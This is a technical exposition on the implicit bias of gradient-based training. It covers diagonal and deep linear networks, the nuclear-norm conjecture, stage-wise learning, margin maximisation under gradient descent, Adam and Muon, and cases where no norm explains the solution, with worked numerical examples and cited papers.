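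$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\psi'(x)=-g,\qquad \psi'(x)=\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\Bigl(\frac{2x}{|d|}\Bigr).$$

So $\psi'(x)$ moves exactly as $x$ itself would under plain gradient flow. Integrating once more, with $\psi(0)=0$, gives

$$\psi(x)=\tfrac12\,x\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\Bigl(\frac{2x}{|d|}\Bigr)-\tfrac14\sqrt{d^2+4x^2}+\tfrac14|d| .$$

Now suppose that the coefficients must satisfy some linear equations $Ax=y$, and that the loss depends only on the errors in those equations. The derivative for coefficient $i$ is then $g_i=\sum_k A_{ki}r_k$, where $r_k$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the left-hand side of equation $k$. If every coefficient starts at zero, then $\psi'(x_i)$ starts at zero too, and at the end of training

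$$\psi'(x_i)=\sum_k A_{ki}\,\nu_k,\qquad \nu_k=-\int r_k\,dt .$$

This is the Lagrange condition for minimising $\sum_i\psi(x_i)$ subject to $Ax=y$. Because $\psi$ is convex, the condition guarantees a minimum. We never need to calculate the numbers $\nu_k$. Any solution of $Ax=y$ that gradient flow reaches is therefore the one with the smallest $\sum_i\psi(x_i)$.

*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) calls such motion a mirror flow, the standard name, and calls $\psi$ the hyperbolic entropy. It also quotes a general theorem for other starting points, by which a mirror flow that starts at $x_0$ ends at the solution with the smallest Bregman divergence from $x_0$. For one coefficient, this divergence is $\psi(x)-\psi(x_0)-\psi'(x_0)(x-x_0)$. With $\psi(x)=x^2/2$ it is half the squared distance, which recovers the standard fact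 that gradient flow on unfactored coefficients ends at the nearest solution.

### Between L2 and L1

When $|d|$ is much larger than the coefficients, $\psi(x)$ is close to $x^2/(2|d|)$, so gradient flow favours a small L2 norm. When $|d|$ is tiny, the slope of $\psi$ at a positive $x$ is close to $\tfrac12\ln(4x/|d|)$. Raising $x$ from 0.1 to 1 adds 1.15 to this slope, while dividing $|d|$ by a million adds 6.9 at every $x$. As $|d|$ shrinks, the slope therefore becomes nearly the same, in relative terms, for all positive coefficients, as it is for an L1 penalty.

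The equation $2x_1+x_2=2$ illustrates the change. If both coefficients start at zero with the same $d$, the endpoint satisfies $\operatorname{arcsinh}(2x_1/|d|)=2\operatorname{arcsinh}(2x_2/|d|)$. This condition and the original equation together determine $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Conserved difference $d$ | Endpoint of gradient flow |
|---|---|
| 20 | (0.800, 0.400) |
| 2 | (0.811, 0.379) |
| 0.2 | (0.900, 0.201) |
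| 0.02 | (0.965, 0.069) |
| 0.0002 | (0.996, 0.007) |

The first row is the L2 solution to three decimals, and the last is close to the L1 solution (1, 0).

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues proved this in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) for a diagonal linear network with coefficients $w_+^2-w_-^2$ and every weight starting at $\alpha$. Since $w_+^2-w_-^2=(w_++w_-)(w_+-w_-)$, this is the same model with $d=4\alpha^2$. They call the two extremes the kernel regime and the rich regime. In the kernel regime, which others call lazy training, the factor $\sqrt{d^2+4x^2}$ hardly changes during training, so the network behaves like a model with fixed features. In the rich regime the factor changes greatly, and once a coefficient begins to grow, its growth speeds up.

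The choice of regime also affects prediction. Suppose that only $r$ of $p$ true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are random Gaussian vectors. According to Woodworth and colleagues, on the order of $r\log p$ examples are enough for the L1 solution to predict well, whereas the L2 solution needs on the order of $p$. With a number of examples between these two, a large start and a small start both fit the training data perfectly, but only the small start predicts well. Woodworth and colleagues observed a similar transition in deep ReLU networks.

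### How small the start must be

In the example, $x_2$ shrinks roughly like $\sqrt d/2$, so dividing $d$ by 100 divides the error by only 10. Convergence is far slower when two inputs are almost equally useful. For the equation $1.1x_1+x_2=1.1$, the L1 solution is again (1, 0), but $d$ must be about $10^{-12}$, instead of 0.02, to bring $x_2$ down to 0.069.

For the general case, Woodworth and colleagues show that training comes within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the smallest L1 norm if $\alpha$ is exponentially small in the number of coefficients divided by $\epsilon$ times that norm. With 1,000 coefficients, a smallest norm of 2 and $\epsilon=0.1$, this means $\alpha<e^{-5000}$, which is too small for any computer to use directly. For the L2 solution, with norm 1 and the same $\epsilon$, an $\alpha$ of about 7 is enough. The L1 bound is a sufficient condition and may be much stricter than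 a given problem requires, but the near-tie above shows that $\alpha$ sometimes does have to be very small. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this explains why experimenters have struggled to show the rich limit clearly in matrix factorisation.

*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) proves that balanced starting weights also improve convergence to the rich regime in diagonal networks. To see why, we write each coefficient as $u_+v_+-u_-v_-$ and start both pairs at the same $(u_0,v_0)$, so that the coefficient starts at zero. The earlier derivation then gives the same $\psi$ with $2(u_0^2+v_0^2)$ in place of $|d|$. For a given product $u_0v_0$, this sum is smallest when the two factors are equal. Starting from (0.01, 0.01), training on $2x_1+x_2=2$ ends at (0.995, 0.010). Starting from (0.1, 0.001), which has the same product, it ends at (0.965, 0.069).

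Starting weights that differ between coefficients change the solution at the L2 end of the range but not at the L1 end. With large conserved differences $d_1$ and $d_2$, gradient flow minimises $x_1^2/d_1+x_2^2/d_2$. If $d_2=8d_1$, it ends at (0.33, 1.33) instead of (0.8, 0.4). With tiny starting weights in the same proportion, it still ends near (1, 0), because $\ln(1/d_1)$ and $\ln(1/d_2)$ differ only by the constant $\ln 8$, which becomes negligible as both logarithms grow.

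### More than two factors

A coefficient with $L$ balanced factors obeys

$$\dot x=-g\,L\,|x|^{2-2/L}.$$

Li (2026) uses this law in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* to show that gradient flow conserves $\sum_i|x_i|^{2/L}$ if the loss does not depend on the overall scale of the coefficients.

Depth strengthens the advantage of large coefficients over small ones. For the earlier equation $1.1x_1+x_2=1.1$, with every factor starting at 0.01, gradient flow ends near (0.71, 0.32) with two factors per coefficient and near (0.999, 0.001) with three. Woodworth and colleagues likewise found that depth speeds up the transition to the L1 regime.

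With equal factors and an initialisation that tends to zero, training without a penalty leads to a non-negative solution with the smallest L1 norm, whatever the depth. Weight decay on the same network with depth $L$ instead induces the $\ell_{2/L}$ quasi-norm, so implicit and explicit regularisation agree at depth 2 but differ from depth 3 on.

From depth 3 on, the proportions of the starting weights can also matter. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that, for almost any starting direction, a vanishing start leads to the solution with the smallest weighted L1 norm,

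$$\sum_i\bigl(t_i^+x_i^++t_i^-x_i^-\bigr),$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the positive and negative parts of $x_i$. Their explanation treats the early phase of training as a race. While all the coefficients are tiny, the errors hardly change, so each coefficient feels a constant pull. The time it needs to grow is a distance, fixed by where its factors start, divided by the strength of that pull. The weights $t_i^+$ and $t_i^-$ are these distances in the two directions.

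When a weight is the product of three factors that all start near a small positive number $c$, the time it takes to grow is roughly proportional to $1/c$. In the equation $2x_1+x_2=2$, the pull on $x_1$ is twice as strong as the pull on $x_2$. If the factors of $x_1$ start at less than half the size of the factors of $x_2$, then $x_2$ grows first and gradient flow ends near $(0, 2)$. With two factors, the growth time depends only on the logarithm of the starting size, so fixed ratios between the starting sizes make no difference as those sizes shrink to zero, and gradient flow minimises the ordinary L1 norm.

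### Singular values of a balanced network

A matrix written as a product $W=W_N\cdots W_1$ behaves in much the same way when its layers are balanced. If $\sigma$ is a singular value of the product, the corresponding singular value of every layer is $\sigma^{1/N}$. A small change to it in one layer changes $\sigma$ by $\sigma^{1-1/N}$ times as much. The gradient for that layer carries the same factor, so each layer contributes $\sigma^{2-2/N}$ to the speed, and there are $N$ layers. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved the resulting equation for any analytic loss $\ell$ and any balanced start:

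$$\dot\sigma_r=-N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,\bigl\langle\nabla\ell(W),\,u_rv_r^\top\bigr\rangle ,$$

where $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the singular vectors and the bracket is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bracket measures how strongly the loss pulls on that direction. Depth enters only through the factor in front, apart from its effect on the path of $W$ itself.

At depth 1, the factor is 1 for every singular value. At depth 2, a singular value of 1 moves 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 under the same pull, and at depth 4 it moves 1,000 times as fast. Small differences in pull therefore turn into large differences in size. Suppose two singular values start at 0.001, the pull on one is always twice the pull on the other, and the singular vectors stay fixed.

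| Depth $N$ | Exponent $2-2/N$ | Weaker value when the stronger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.0038 |

At depth 2, the weaker value grows like the square root of the stronger one. At depth 3 or more, it levels off however large the stronger one becomes, and at depth 3 it never exceeds 0.008.

The singular vectors rotate during training, and their motion is harder to describe. Arora and colleagues show that these vectors can stay fixed only when they align with the singular vectors of the gradient. In their experiments, which used 2,000 entries of a random 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 and 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens data set, this alignment held for as long as the singular values kept changing. In both cases the singular values grew slowly near zero and then rose quickly, more abruptly at depth 3 than at depth 2.

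### The nuclear-norm conjecture

If gradient flow on products of numbers favours a small L1 norm, gradient flow on products of matrices might favour a small nuclear norm, which is the L1 norm of the singular values. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied this idea for symmetric matrices $X=UU^\top$ with no negative eigenvalues, where $U$ is square and so puts no limit on the rank. The data are measurements $\langle A_i,X\rangle=y_i$ with known symmetric matrices $A_i$. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that if the endpoint of gradient flow has a limit as a full-rank starting $X$ is scaled down towards zero, and that limit fits the data, then it has the smallest nuclear norm of all the matrices that fit.

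They proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning $A_iA_j=A_jA_i$ for every pair, when training starts from a multiple of the identity. Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors. In that basis $X$ stays diagonal throughout training, and each eigenvalue follows the law for a single coefficient with equal factors. The eigenvalues are never negative, so their sum is both their L1 norm and the nuclear norm of $X$. With the single measurement matrix $A=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $y=2$, the eigenvalues of a solution satisfy $2x_1+x_2=2$. As the starting value shrinks to zero, the solution approaches $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$.

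The proof does not depend on how the errors shrink over time, so it also covers training in which each infinitesimal step uses only some of the measurements, as long as training ends with zero error.

The theorem does not cover most problems of interest. In matrix completion, where the data are some entries of an unknown matrix, the measurement matrices usually do not commute. Even for a 2-by-2 symmetric matrix, the measurement matrices for entries (1, 1) and (1, 2) do not commute. When $A_1$ and $A_2$ do not commute, moving $X$ a little along $A_1$, then $A_2$, then back along each in turn leaves it slightly displaced in a new direction, like the parked car in the section on conservation laws. A contrived sequence of errors could therefore move $X$ almost anywhere, so a general proof would have to use the actual behaviour of the errors. Gunasekar and colleagues expected the errors to vary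 smoothly enough to make these displacements negligible when $X$ starts small.

Their evidence for the general conjecture was numerical. They took symmetric 3-by-3 matrices with four observed entries, tried all 15 valid patterns of positions and filled each with every combination of ten values between −1 and 1. They kept those of the 150,000 problems that had a solution without negative eigenvalues. When $U$ started with norm $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-5}$, most runs ended close to the smallest possible nuclear norm, and the largest deviation could have been numerical error. When $U$ started with norm 1, the pattern was weaker.

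On MovieLens, with 943 users and 1,682 films, the match was looser.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm that fits the ratings | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Factorising the matrix made a very large difference compared with training it directly. But the factorised solution's nuclear norm was 6 per cent above the minimum, and its test error was lower than that of the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. Gunasekar and colleagues attributed such gaps to an initialisation that was not small enough, to numerical error, or possibly to the conjecture being too strong.

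### Matrix completion against nuclear-norm minimisation

Arora and colleagues tested the conjecture with few observed entries, where the matrix of smallest nuclear norm can differ from the matrix of lowest rank. With enough entries the two are the same, so any method that finds the true matrix agrees with the conjecture. Arora and colleagues point out that a 2018 proof of the conjecture covers only such cases, because it assumes measurements that nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.

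One experiment used linear networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 to complete random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. Every hidden layer had 100 units, so the architecture did not limit the rank. The step size and the standard deviation of the starting weights were both $10^{-3}$, and the results were compared with the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

With many observed entries, all the methods recovered the true matrix. With few, the networks found matrices with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank (a continuous version of the rank) than nuclear-norm minimisation did, and they reconstructed the missing entries better. This pattern was stronger at depth 3 than at depth 2, and depth 4 gave almost the same results as depth 3.

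Reducing the starting weights to a half and then a quarter of their original size moved the depth-2 results further towards low rank and did not visibly change the deeper ones. This fits the theory above, in which two factors need a far smaller start than three to reach their limit. The finite start also could not explain the gap between the depth-2 solutions and the nuclear-norm minimiser, because shrinking the start widened that gap. The experiments still could not settle a claim about the limit of vanishing starting weights. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) later refuted the conjecture with an explicit counterexample, and *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) constructed completion problems in which every norm grows towards infinity.

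However, Arora and colleagues proved that the result for commuting measurements extends to networks of depth $N \ge 3$. As the initialisation, a multiple of the identity, shrinks to zero, these networks also converge to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Weight decay would instead induce the Schatten-$2/N$ quasi-norm, and the implicit and explicit penalties also differ in diagonal networks.

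### One direction at a time

The results so far concern where training ends. When training starts from small weights, the loss typically has long plateaus with sudden drops between them. On each plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. At the first saddle, all the weights are zero.

In the simplest case, the data include the whole target matrix. If $X=UU^\top$ starts at $\alpha I$ and the target has eigenvalues $\mu_i$, each eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ of $X$ obeys $\dot\sigma_i=2\sigma_i(\mu_i-\sigma_i)$. The solution is a logistic curve that stays near zero until about time $\ln(1/\alpha)/(2\mu_i)$ and then rises quickly to $\mu_i$. For target eigenvalues 2 and 1 and $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the eigenvalues of $X$ rise at about times 3.5 and 6.9. At time 5 they are 1.99 and 0.02, so $X$ is almost exactly the best rank-one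 approximation of the target.

In this case the order of learning does not affect the endpoint, because only one matrix has zero loss. When entries are missing, the order can matter, because gradient flow stops at the first stage whose matrix fits the observed entries.

Li and colleagues describe the general process as an algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It starts from the zero matrix. At each stage it finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest, which is the top eigenvector of the negative gradient. It adds a tiny column to $U$ in that direction and runs gradient descent until the gradient vanishes. It stops if the result fits as well as any matrix can, and otherwise adds another column.

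Gradient flow follows the same path because its equations are nearly linear close to a saddle. The component along the fastest-growing direction therefore outgrows all the others exponentially, and it has longer to do so when the displacement from the saddle is smaller. Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to the path of the first stage as the starting weights shrink to zero, provided that the top eigenvalue is unique. For later stages they also assume that the flow approaches the next saddle with some component along its top direction. They checked the whole path on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 per cent of its entries observed. Over 20 random starts at each scale, the distance between the paths of gradient descent and the algorithm shrank towards zero as the starting weights shrank.

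Depth makes the stages more distinct. With two layers, the wait near the first saddle grows like $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the starting product. With $L\ge3$ balanced layers, it grows like $\alpha^{-(1-2/L)}$. At $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and the same pull, the wait is about 14 units of time at depth 2 and 100 at depth 3, ignoring constant factors. Li and colleagues conclude that deeper networks should find low-rank solutions more readily at practical starting scales.

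Diagonal networks also move from saddle to saddle, but the number of active coefficients need not rise at each stage. Zhao and colleagues extend Pesme and Flammarion's 2023 analysis, which describes the path as another algorithm. While the network stays at a saddle, the pull on each inactive coefficient accumulates, and the first coefficient to reach its threshold becomes active. The network then quickly minimises the loss over the active coefficients. None of them can change sign during that step, but one may shrink to zero, become inactive and grow again later. Zhao and colleagues prove that this algorithm ends after finitely many stages at the solution with the smallest weighted L1 norm.

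### Stage-wise learning with noisy gradients

These results describe gradient flow, whereas practical training estimates its gradients from small batches. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied how this noise affects the stages. A target matrix $M$ generates the data, and the network learns to reproduce its singular values $s$, which they call modes. They model stochastic gradient descent as gradient flow plus random noise whose size depends on the current weights. If the weights are balanced and the network's singular vectors match those of $M$, each mode follows its own equation. When the labels contain no noise, the random part of that equation has variance per unit of time

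$$\frac{2\eta}{b}\,L^2\,(s-w)^2\,w^{4(L-1)/L},$$

where $w$ is the amount of the mode learned so far, $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ the batch size and $L$ the depth.

The noise is small at the start, when $w$ is small, and vanishes again when $w=s$. It peaks at $w=s/2$ for two layers and at $w=0.6s$ for four. A peak in the noise along a mode therefore shows that the network is partway through learning that mode.

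The experiments used 12-by-12 layers, a target with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, a batch size of 1 and small random starting weights. Stochastic gradient descent still learned the modes in descending order, although more slowly than gradient descent did, and the noise peaked as the formula predicts. However, the model predicted speed poorly. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all three modes, while a simulation of the model took about 30.

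Corlouer and colleagues also checked whether their two assumptions held. The network's singular vectors mostly matched those of the target, apart from brief disturbances while it was learning a mode. To measure balance, they divided the Frobenius norm of the imbalance between neighbouring layers by the sum of the norms of the two matrices in the balance condition. Starting from ordinary random weights, this ratio fell during training, mostly because the weights grew. The imbalance itself hardly changed, as the conservation law predicts. For two layers of this size, weight growth with a constant imbalance would reduce the ratio from about 0.5 to about 0.014.

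Weights balanced at the start stayed approximately balanced, and the ratio remained far below any value reached from a random start. The noise formula still described the runs from random weights well, so in these networks the equations for balanced weights were useful even when balance was only approximate.

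## When the bias of training is a norm and when it is not

In a diagonal linear network with two factors per coefficient, training without a penalty ends at the data-fitting solution that minimises a known function $R$, whose form depends only on the starting weights. Whether other networks have such a function depends largely on the loss. For classification losses, there is a general result with $R$ equal to the squared norm of the weights, although training may reach only a stationary point of the problem of minimising $R$. For the squared loss, there are simple counterexamples. In one, with a 2-by-2 matrix, no norm determines which solution training reaches. In another, with a single ReLU neuron, no function of the weights does.

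### Classification and the margin

A network with one output $f(x)$ can classify inputs as $+1$ or $-1$ by the sign of the output. Let $q_i=y_if(x_i)$, where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, so that $q_i$ is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The exponential loss $\ell=\sum_i e^{-q_i}$ approaches zero as the $q_i$ grow but never reaches it, so the weights grow without limit. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, where $L$ is the depth for a ReLU network without biases. This doesn't change the sign of the output, so the predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector $\theta$.

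The smallest $q_i$ is the margin, and dividing it by $\|\theta\|^L$ gives the normalised margin $\gamma$, which also depends only on direction. Weights with normalised margin $\gamma$ need a norm of $\gamma^{-1/L}$ to reach a margin of 1. The direction with the largest $\gamma$ therefore solves the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

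Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that gradient flow approaches stationary points of this problem. They assume that the loss at some time falls below 1, which means that every example is on the correct side. The key step is to show that a smoothed version of $\gamma$ never decreases. Let $\rho=\|\theta\|$. Homogeneity gives $\theta\cdot\nabla q_i=Lq_i$, and no $q_i$ is below $\ln(1/\ell)$, so

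$$\theta\cdot\dot\theta=L\sum_iq_ie^{-q_i}\ \ge\ L\,\ell\ln(1/\ell).$$

Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$, which is at least $(\theta\cdot\dot\theta)^2/\rho^2$. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $\ell\ln(1/\ell)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\ln(1/\ell)\ \ge\ L\,\frac{d}{dt}\ln\rho .$$

The ratio $\ln(1/\ell)/\rho^L$ therefore never decreases. For $n$ examples it differs from $\gamma$ by at most $\ln n/\rho^L$, which vanishes as the weights grow.

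The ratio stops rising only when the direction of $\theta$ stops changing. The velocity $\sum_ie^{-q_i}y_i\nabla f(x_i)$ is then parallel to $\theta$, and examples whose $q_i$ stay well above the margin contribute almost nothing to the sum. Together, these two properties are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints. They require $\theta$ to be a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality. Lyu and Li proved that every limit direction satisfies these conditions, and Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction converges.

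The theorem covers the logistic and cross-entropy losses. For gradient flow it applies to ReLU networks, but for gradient descent with finite steps it requires the network's output to be a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ReLU. It also excludes networks with bias terms, although Lyu and Li found in experiments that the normalised margin rises in those networks too.

### What the margin result implies for the induced penalty

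If training solved the margin problem exactly, the induced penalty would describe the outcome of training without weight decay. All weights that compute the same function satisfy the same constraints, so the solution would be the function with the smallest induced penalty among those with a margin of at least 1. For a fully connected linear network, that means the smallest L2 norm, and for a diagonal network of depth $L$, the smallest $\ell_{2/L}$ quasi-norm. In regression, unpenalised training of deep diagonal networks from tiny weights favours a small L1 norm instead.

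Consider a diagonal network with two factors per coefficient and one training example, the input (2, 1) with label $+1$. The constraint is $2\beta_1+\beta_2\ge1$, and the solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0.5, 0). If the two factors of each coefficient start equal and positive, gradient flow gives $\dot\beta_1=4\beta_1e^{-q}$ and $\dot\beta_2=2\beta_2e^{-q}$, so $\ln\beta_1$ grows exactly twice as fast as $\ln\beta_2$. The direction of $\beta$ therefore approaches (1, 0) from any such start, large or small. In regression, a large start would have led to the L2 solution.

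Training can approach this limit very slowly. Starting from (1, 1), the coefficients pass through (100, 10), where $\beta_2$ is still a tenth of $\beta_1$ even though the loss has fallen to $e^{-210}$, or about $10^{-91}$. Lyu and Li show that in general the norm of the weights grows only like $(\ln t)^{1/L}$. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size of 0.01, and after 10,000 passes through the data the normalised margin was about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ and still rising. With a step size that grew as the loss fell, the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$ and the margin reached about $1.2\times10^{-3}$. A theorem about the limit may therefore only loosely describe the direction of a network's weights after ordinary training.

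However, every KKT point is balanced. At such a point $\theta=\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\nabla f(x_i)$ with $\lambda_i\ge0$. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, taking the inner product of the $w$ components of this equation with $w$ gives $\|w\|^2=\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\,v\max(0,w\cdot x_i)$. Multiplying the $v$ component by $v$ gives the same sum, so $\|w\|^2=v^2$. This agrees with the conservation law, since the initial imbalance stays fixed and becomes negligible relative to the weights as they grow.

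### Stationary points that are not minima

A KKT point satisfies a first-order condition, like a point with zero gradient in an unconstrained problem. If the constraints were linear, this condition would guarantee a global minimum, but the output of a network with several layers isn't linear in its weights. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, examined when gradient flow reaches a minimum and found that it can miss even a local one.

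One example where training does not find the minimum-norm solution is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons and two training inputs, $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both labelled $+1$. If the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive outgoing weight, and the second starts inactive on both, the second receives no gradient and never changes, while the first grows without limit. After rescaling to margin 1, the limit has $w_1=(0,2)$, $v_1=2$ and a second neuron equal to zero, with a squared norm of 8. If each neuron instead handled one input, the squared norm would be about 3.88 at the same margin.

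The limit isn't a local minimum either. In terms of the products $v_kw_k$, the first neuron is $(0, 4)$ and the second is zero. Changing them to $(-0.05, 3.8)$ and $(0.1, 0)$ keeps both outputs at 1 and lowers the squared norm to 7.80. The limit still satisfies the first-order condition because a neuron with $w=0$ and $v=0$ has no first-order effect on the output.

With Gaussian starting weights, this start has a probability of about 0.6 per cent, so the failure is rare with these data. When it happens, the norm can be much larger than necessary. If the inputs are $(\pm1,h)$ with a small $h$, the single active neuron needs a squared norm of $2/h$, while two neurons need less than 4.

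Vardi and colleagues give conditions that rule out some or all of these failures.

| Network at the limit | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | Global minimum | Possibly not even a local minimum |
| Two layers, no shared weights, every hidden neuron nonzero | Global minimum | Possibly not even a local minimum |
| Two layers, no shared weights, every hidden neuron with nonzero input on every example | Global minimum | Local minimum, possibly not global |
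| Two layers, shared weights, nonzero inputs as above | Possibly not even a local minimum | Possibly not even a local minimum |
| Diagonal, three or more layers, nonzero inputs as above | Possibly not even a local minimum | Possibly not even a local minimum |

The last row matters for the claim that deep diagonal networks minimise an $\ell_{2/L}$ quasi-norm. At depth 3 and with balanced positive factors, $\beta_i^{-1/3}$ falls at a rate proportional to input $i$. The coefficient for which it reaches zero first grows without limit, while the other stays finite. For the input (2, 1), this is the second coefficient if its factors start at more than twice the size of the first's. The direction then approaches (0, 1), whose factors have a squared norm of 3, although those of (0.5, 0) have a squared norm of only 1.89. At depth 2, the direction always approached (1, 0).

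Vardi and colleagues prove a weaker result for linear networks of any depth, including those with shared weights. With the other layers fixed, each layer has the smallest norm that achieves the margin, so lowering the total norm without losing the margin requires changing at least two layers at once.

### Which margin Adam and Muon favour

The L2 norm appears in the margin problem because gradient descent measures steps in that norm. Other optimisers measure steps differently. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so most weights move by similar amounts whatever the size of their gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, replaces a running average of the gradient matrix with a matrix that has the same singular vectors and all singular values equal to 1.

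*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that both optimisers converge in direction to KKT points of the margin problem, but with other norms in place of the L2 norm. The norm is the largest absolute value of any weight for Adam and the largest singular value of any layer for Muon.

These norms can lead to different functions. Adam behaves approximately like sign descent, which moves every weight at the same speed. In the diagonal network above, with input (2, 1) and positive starting factors, sign descent makes all the factors grow equally, so the direction of $\beta$ approaches (1, 1). Scaled to margin 1, the solution is (1/3, 1/3), which minimises the largest weight. Gradient flow led to (0.5, 0), so in this case the optimiser determines whether the classifier uses one input or both.

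Muon has a similar effect on matrices. Over all two-layer factorisations $W=W_2W_1$ of a given $W$, the minimum of the largest singular value in either layer is the square root of the largest singular value of $W$. This penalty depends only on the largest singular value of $W$, so unlike the nuclear norm, it does not encourage the others to be zero.

The theorem for Adam omits the small constant that practitioners add to the denominator. Wang and colleagues kept it in a 2021 analysis and found a bias towards the L2 margin instead, because the constant dominates the denominator once the gradients become tiny. Gronich and Vardi argue that in practice the constant is negligible throughout training. They also assume that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin, and that the step sizes shrink faster than $t^{1/L-1}$ but still sum to infinity.

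The theorems require smooth activations such as the squared ReLU, but they also hold for the ordinary ReLU under an extra condition, which is met if each neuron eventually stops switching between active and inactive on the training examples. This condition seemed to fail in the ReLU experiments on networks with one hidden layer, trained to separate even from odd digits among 2,048 MNIST images. Even so, for both activations, gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Muon the largest margin in its own norm, and Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) the largest margins in the third norm measured.

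Some of these alternatives have a counterpart to balance. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study training in which $\nabla\psi(W_l)$, rather than $W_l$, follows the negative gradient, for a convex function $\psi$ with convex conjugate $\psi^*$. They prove that the difference in $\psi^*(\nabla\psi(W_l))$ between neighbouring layers stays constant. As in the ordinary law, this holds because the time derivative of the quantity is $-\langle W_l,\nabla_{W_l}\ell\rangle$, which homogeneity makes equal for all layers.

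With $\psi=\tfrac12\|W\|_F^2$, this is the familiar conservation law. With a version of the hyperbolic entropy, the conserved quantity is the difference between sums of $\sqrt{w^2+\lambda}$ over the weights, which approach the L1 norm as the weights grow. The network then converges in direction to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the L1 norm of the weights at a fixed margin. A larger $\lambda$ leads to the same problem but can make convergence exponentially slower.

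### A matrix with one missing entry

In regression the loss can reach zero at finite weights, so the weights need not grow and the argument about margins doesn't apply. Razin and Cohen showed how badly norms can then fail with a 2-by-2 matrix that has one missing entry $z$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} z&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $-1$ for every $z$, so the two singular values always have product 1. The sum of their $p$-th powers is smallest when both equal 1, which happens at $z=0$. Every Schatten norm and quasi-norm is therefore smallest at $z=0$, and vanishing weight decay on a linear network of any depth gives the same solution.

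The rank is 2 for every $z$, but the matrix gets closer to rank one as $|z|$ grows. Razin and Cohen measure this with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, normalised to sum to one.

| Missing entry $z$ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.618, 0.618 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10, 0.099 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
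| 100 | 100.01, 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Suppose that a linear network with at least two layers, each at least two units wide, starts from balanced weights whose product has a positive determinant. Under gradient flow, a singular value of a balanced network moves at a speed proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/L}$, so it cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant therefore stays positive:

$$W_{11}W_{22}>W_{12}W_{21}.$$

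As the network fits the data, the right-hand side approaches 1 while $W_{22}$ approaches 0, so $W_{11}$ grows without limit. If the loss is $\tfrac12\times10^{-4}$, no observed entry is off by more than 0.01, so $|W_{11}|$ exceeds $0.99^2/0.01\approx98$. Any norm or quasi-norm of $W$ grows at least in proportion to $|W_{11}|$, up to constants, so all of them go to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the effective rank falls to 1.

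The argument assumes that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen prove this only for depth 2 when the product starts at $\alpha I$ with $0<\alpha\le1$, and rely on experiments for other cases. The divergence is slow. At depth 2 from such a start, $W_{11}$ grows roughly like $(6t)^{1/3}$ late in training, so it takes about 170,000 units of time to reach 100.

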